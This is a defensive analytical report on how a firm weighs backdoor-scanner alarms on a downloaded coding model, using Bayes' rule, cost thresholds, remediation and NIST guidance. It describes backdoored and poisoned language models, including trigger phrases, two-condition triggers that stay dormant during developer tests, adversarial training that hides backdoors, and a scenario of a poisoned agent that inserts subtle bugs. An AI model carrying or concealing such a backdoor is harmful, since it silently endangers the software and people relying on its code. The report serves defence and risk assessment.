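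- warn other people who have downloaded it
- accuse someone of tampering

These decisions need different evidence, partly because mistakes vary in how much harm they do and whom they harm. A firm that replaces a harmless model wastes some of its own money, but accusing an innocent publisher damages the publisher's reputation. The decisions also depend on different facts. The firm can reject a model without knowing who altered it, but it needs to know that before accusing anyone. It can also warn other users that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code without knowing whether anybody planted the phrase.

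### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose the alarm came from a scanner like Microsoft's, which caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor:

P(backdoor, given an alarm) = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of such models that have backdoors, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Nobody knows *p* for coding models on public repositories, so the 1% used here is illustrative. The value of *f* is uncertain too, because 13 clean models are too few to rule out a rate of about 21%.

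Imagine 10,000 models like the firm's, of which 100 have backdoors. The scanner flags 88 of those. With a false positive rate of 21%, it also flags about 2,080 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 4% of its alarms are genuine. With a rate of 1%, it flags 99 clean models and 47% of its alarms are genuine. The answer changes just as much with the assumed share of backdoored models:

| Share of models with backdoors | Genuine alarms if *f* is 21% | Genuine alarms if *f* is 1% |
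|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1% | 4% | 47% |
| 10% | 32% | 91% |

The detection rate matters much less than the false positive rate. If the scanner caught 75% of backdoors instead of 88%, the 47% would fall only to 43%. Deployers would therefore learn more from tests on clean models than from further tests on backdoored ones. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

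The firm can avoid much of this problem if the scanner returns a suspected trigger phrase that the firm can test. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that, of the three detectors they compared, only theirs could recover a trigger and bring out the behaviour. Suppose the engineer gives the model 100 new programming tasks, each with and without the phrase. If 8 of the programs are insecure without it and 70 with it, the phrase makes the model's code less secure, however rare backdoors are. The tasks should be new because the scanner picks the phrases that looked worst on its own prompts, and some of those will have looked bad by chance. A weight classifier's score can't be checked this way, because running the classifier again on the same file gives the same score whether or not it is right.

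The base rate still matters if the firm wants to know whether somebody planted the phrase, because an ordinary model can also write worse code after odd text. The engineer could test the phrase on the base model. If that model's code gets worse by the same amount, the third party's fine-tuning probably isn't the cause.

### When to refuse a model

Let *q* be the chance that the model will cause harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of refusing it. Installing the model costs *qL* on average, and refusing it costs *C*. The firm should therefore refuse if *qL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as

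*q* > *C* / *L*

Suppose finding and setting up a replacement model would cost a firm $20,000. If insecure code could cost the firm $2 million, the firm should refuse the model when the chance of that loss is above 1%. If the loss would be only $200,000, the threshold is 10%.

If we assume for now that every backdoor leads to the full loss, an alarm that is genuine 4% of the time means an expected loss of $80,000 for a firm with $2 million at stake and $8,000 for a firm with $200,000 at stake. The first firm should refuse the model and the second should install it, so two firms can correctly make opposite decisions from the same alarm. If the alarm is genuine 47% of the time, both should refuse.

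The rule treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a small loss that is certain. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million should refuse at a lower probability than the rule gives. The replacement could also have a backdoor. If it has passed the same scan, the chance is at most about 0.15% on these figures. With $2 million at stake, that adds at most about $3,000 to the cost of refusing.

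A more important complication is that a backdoor does no harm unless something triggers it. If only one in five backdoors would ever activate in the firm's work, an alarm with a 4% chance of being genuine means a 0.8% chance of harm, and even the firm with $2 million at stake should install the model. But the firm can't estimate that fraction without knowing something about the trigger, and it shouldn't assume that a rare trigger is safe. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker whose agents inside a company slip a secret passphrase into its files, where the coding model will read it.

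The firm can also install the model with restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend several for models that nobody can fully trust, including narrow tasks, isolated environments and monitoring of the model's intermediate reasoning. Suppose such measures would cost the firm $5,000 and reduce the possible loss from $2 million to $200,000. At a 4% chance of harm, the average costs are:

| Decision | Average cost |
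|---|---|
| Install without restrictions | $80,000 |
| Install with restrictions | $13,000 |
| Refuse | $20,000 |

With these figures, restricting the model has the lowest expected loss when the chance of harm is between about 0.3% and 7.5%. At 47%, refusing the model has a much lower expected loss than restricting it.

How much a restriction reduces the loss depends on what the alteration does. An isolated environment could stop a model from stealing the firm's files, but it wouldn't help if the model wrote a flawed login system that a programmer copied into the firm's product. A firm that knows only that someone altered the model has to guess which restrictions will help, or pay for several.

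### When further examination is worth paying for

An examination is worth paying for only if the result could change the firm's decision. Take the alarm with a 4% chance of harm again, and suppose the firm can only install or refuse. An ideal examination would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful, so the firm would pay for a replacement only in the 4% of cases where it needed one, at an average cost of $800. If $2 million is at stake, the firm would otherwise refuse the model and spend $20,000, so the examination is worth up to $19,200. If $200,000 is at stake, it would otherwise install the model and lose $8,000 on average, so the examination is worth up to $7,200. As long as the possible loss is greater than the cost of refusing, the value is

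(the smaller of *qL* and *C*) − *qC*

If the firm with $2 million at stake could also restrict the model on the terms above, the value would fall from $19,200 to $12,200, because the firm would have a cheaper way to handle its uncertainty.

Examining a model has no value when the result wouldn't change the decision. If the worst possible loss were $15,000, the firm would install the model whatever the examination found, since replacing it would cost more. Similarly, a file that fails its signed hash check isn't worth studying if a good copy is free, since the firm would replace it anyway.

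Real examinations miss some harmful alterations, which can make them worthless to the firms with the most to lose. Suppose an examination finds 60% of harmful alterations and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm drops from 4% to about 1.6%. That is still above the 1% threshold for a firm with $2 million at stake, which would refuse the model whatever the result and so should not pay for the examination. A firm with $200,000 at stake would otherwise have installed the model. For that firm, the examination offers a 2.4% chance of avoiding a $200,000 loss by spending $20,000 on a replacement, which makes it worth about $4,300. The firm with more at stake would need an examination that catches at least three quarters of harmful alterations for a clean result to change its decision.

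It makes sense to start with the easiest examinations. Emailing the publisher to ask what changed takes almost no effort, and the engineer can check some of the possible answers. For example, if the publisher replies that the file is a quantised copy of an earlier release, the engineer can quantise that release and compare the result with the file.

### Cleaning, warning and accusing

The firm can remove hidden data from a model's weights with a tool like GrayShield even without a finding, as long as it keeps a copy of the original file as evidence.

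Cleaning out a backdoor is harder, because the engineer needs the trigger to test whether it worked. If a phrase produced insecure code 70% of the time before cleaning and 8% afterwards, the same as without the phrase, the cleaning has probably removed that phrase's effect. Cleaning can also make backdoors harder to detect, as adversarial training did in an Anthropic experiment cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues. A clean scan after such training is therefore weaker evidence than a clean scan before it. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem and warn that weaknesses may remain in a cleaned model. The firm would be wise to keep some restrictions on a model it has cleaned, especially if it never found the trigger.

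Other users may need a warning before the firm fully understands the problem. If a file doesn't match its publisher's signed hash, the firm can tell people not to run it, and they can check their own copies in seconds. If the firm has a phrase that reliably makes the model write insecure code, it can publish the test for others to repeat even if it doesn't know the cause, as CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek-R1 showed.

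A score alone is a poor basis for a public warning. Even if 47% of alarms are genuine, more than half of such warnings would be false, and readers could not check them. The firm could still send the score privately to the publisher or the repository. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* of December 2025 advises organisations that use AI in their cyber defences to share the findings with their context and a confidence score, which is good advice for findings from backdoor scanners too.

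Publishing a trigger also puts people who still run the model at risk, because anyone who reads it can use it against them. The firm should usually tell the repository first, so that it can take the model down.

An accusation needs much stronger evidence. Let *g* be the chance that the accused person planted the backdoor, *B* the benefit of a true accusation and *H* the harm of a false one. Accusing someone does more good than harm on average only if *gB* is greater than (1 − *g*)*H*, so the threshold is

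*g* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the firm should be more than 90% sure that the publisher planted the backdoor before accusing it. Suppose the firm's alarm has a 47% chance of being genuine, and publishers plant half of all backdoors, while the rest come from base models, poisoned datasets or stolen accounts. The chance that this publisher is guilty is then only about 24%, which is far too low for an accusation. But with $2 million at stake, the firm should still refuse the model, because any chance of a backdoor above 1% is enough to justify refusal.

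Finding a working trigger could make it nearly certain that the model has a backdoor-like behaviour, but still not show who was responsible. Reese and colleagues note that models can develop vulnerabilities on their own, which makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. To make the accusation, the firm would need evidence about people, such as an upload log, or poisoned examples in the publisher's own training data along with some sign that the publisher put them there.

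### When the model is already in use

If the firm discovers the alteration after installing the model, replacing the model prevents new damage, but code the old model wrote remains in the firm's products. The firm then has to decide which code to check or rewrite, and knowing what the alteration does can save the most money at this step.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the alternative with a fictional scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives steal login details from engineers at an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that passes the filters. Training on this text produces the coding agent that adds bugs only to American software. The bugs are subtle, such as faults in unusual login cases or errors that appear only when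 two operations happen at once. Millions of engineers use the agent, including some at banks and defence contractors.

Nine months later, researchers at the company discover the compromise. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell which of it is poisoned. Governments and companies treat every system updated in those nine months as compromised and end up rewriting years of infrastructure.

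The cost is so high largely because the victims know that the agent was compromised but can't trace what it did. Suppose the firm is in a smaller version of this situation. It has accepted 40,000 code changes from its model over nine months, and a careful review costs $50 per change. The table shows how much it would have to review in four cases:

| What the firm knows | Changes to review | Cost |
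|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the model at an unknown time | 40,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Someone altered the installed file one month ago | 4,400 | $220,000 |
| The model switches off certificate checks, and a text search finds 900 possible cases | 900 | $45,000 |
| The trigger is a phrase that appears in 300 logged prompts | 300 | $15,000 |

The second row doesn't require knowing what the alteration does, so a dated presence finding can also save a lot of money. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking periodically that the model in use still matches a reference hash. If the firm checked weekly, a change to the installed file could affect only about 1,000 code changes before the firm noticed. The checks would not have helped in Banerjee and Aarne's own scenario, because the model was poisoned during training.

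The savings in the last two rows depend on how complete the firm's account of the effect is. Inexact versions of a trigger often work too, so the firm would have to search for those as well. There may be a second trigger it hasn't found. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two conditions at once, such as an American codebase and a particular company's name, so that they don't activate during the developer's own tests. If the firm found only the American codebase condition, it would review more code than necessary, which is expensive but safe. If it found one company's name and didn't realise that several others worked too, it would review too little.

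Searching for a trigger also requires records of what the model read. For a coding agent, these include the system prompt, the programmer's requests and the files the agent opened. NIST recommends preserving AI systems' inputs, outputs, decision chains and logs. A firm that deleted these records to save space would fall under the first row of the table, or the second if it knew the date.

Rewriting everything, as the victims do in the scenario, would rarely be the best response. The threshold for refusing a model also works for individual pieces of code. A 1% chance of a serious flaw might justify rewriting a payment system, but it wouldn't justify rewriting the page that shows the canteen menu. A reviewer can also find some of the flaws by reading the code, without knowing anything about the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers so that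 employees can use them to check one another's work. The firm could likewise have another developer's model review all 40,000 changes, then spend its programmers' time on the systems where a missed bug would do the most harm.

### What each finding permits

The table below shows what the firm could reasonably do with each kind of finding. The middle column assumes the firm has no other evidence. Whether the firm should refuse the model still depends on the stakes.

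| Finding | What it permits | What it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| The file does not match its signed hash | Discarding it, downloading it again and telling others that the file differs | Describing what the model does, or naming a culprit |
| The file matches its signed hash | Ruling out changes made after signing | Calling the model safe |
| A detector gives a high backdoor score but no trigger | Restricting the model, examining it, or refusing it if enough is at stake | Announcing a backdoor, or choosing which past outputs to redo |
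| The weights contain hidden data | Overwriting the data, keeping a copy and looking for a program that could unpack it | Calling the data malware, or assuming that the model's replies have changed |
| A comparison with the base model points to a topic or word | Testing that topic first and asking the publisher about it | Treating the topic as a trigger, or the change as tampering |
| The model carries a known ownership mark | Asking the owner whether this copy is authorised | Assuming that the model has no other backdoor |
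| A phrase reliably makes the model misbehave | Refusing or restricting the model, searching past prompts for the phrase and warning others | Saying that someone planted it, or that no other phrase works |
| The model behaves badly on some topic, with no sign of tampering | Choosing another model for that work and publishing the test | Expecting a fresh copy to behave better |
| A log shows who changed the file, and that they had no authority | Reporting that person to the repository | Describing what the change does |
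| A scan finds nothing | Installing the model if the remaining risk is low enough for what is at stake | Claiming that there is no backdoor |

Findings can support each other. A high backdoor score alone might justify only a closer look. But if a comparison of the weights also points to login code in a model the publisher fine-tuned for drawing charts, the engineer has a specific and fairly alarming behaviour to test. A second score from a similar classifier would add much less, since the same quirk in the weights could have falsely raised both scores.

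### Official guidance

NIST's draft profile covers many of the same decisions. It follows the six functions of the agency's general cybersecurity framework, which Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under "protect", NIST advises organisations to keep regularly tested backups of validated model versions so they can recover quickly from poisoning or another compromise. It also recommends limiting or isolating agents that can run arbitrary code, or requiring approval for their actions.

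A good backup makes it cheaper to refuse a model. If it cut the firm's replacement cost from $20,000 to $2,000, the threshold for refusal would fall from 1% to 0.1% with $2 million at stake, so the firm could justify refusing the model on much weaker evidence. But NIST also warns that earlier versions may share the fault, in which case building a sound replacement could be difficult. If the engineer has found a trigger, it would be sensible to try it on the backup before switching.

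NIST recommends that organisations using AI in their cyber defences decide in advance what should cause them to roll back a component. It leaves the choice of triggers to them, and one way to choose is to compare the probability of harm with *C*/*L*. NIST also suggests judging the size of an incident by the damage to the model's integrity, the amount of sensitive data exposed and how long the model was unavailable. The firm would have to count the code its model had already written as well, which could easily be the largest cost.

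Microsoft and Reese et al. both advise against relying on one safeguard. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defence that includes testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Reese et al. add checks on where the model and its data came from, and recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models for critical systems.

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose one check misses 12% of backdoors and another misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, 4.8% of backdoors get past both. If the second check catches nothing that the first misses, the figure is still 12%. Two scanners that look for fixed trigger phrases will probably be closer to the second case, so a deployer would gain more by pairing a scanner with a review of the model's code.

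*AI Incident Management*, a NIST workshop presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposes dividing incidents into two categories, similar to the division between presence and effect findings. One category covers attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning and compromised supply chains. The other covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a model that makes up facts or encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans separate guidance for each.

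The resemblance is only partial. The first category requires an act "without lawful authority", so it covers tampering but not routine alterations. The second excludes harm that results from a compromise, so a model that writes insecure code would belong in the first category if an attacker caused the behaviour and in the second if training caused it by accident. A firm that has just discovered the insecure code usually can't tell which happened. It would have to start with the steps both cases require, such as restricting the model and saving the logs, and classify the incident later.

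NIST's latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), open for comment until 18 December 2026, classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and is intended for readers including people who deploy AI systems. A common vocabulary should help them compare reports. But a firm whose only evidence is a failed hash check could classify the attack only by stage, since the file must have changed after the publisher signed it. The firm would not know the attacker's goal.
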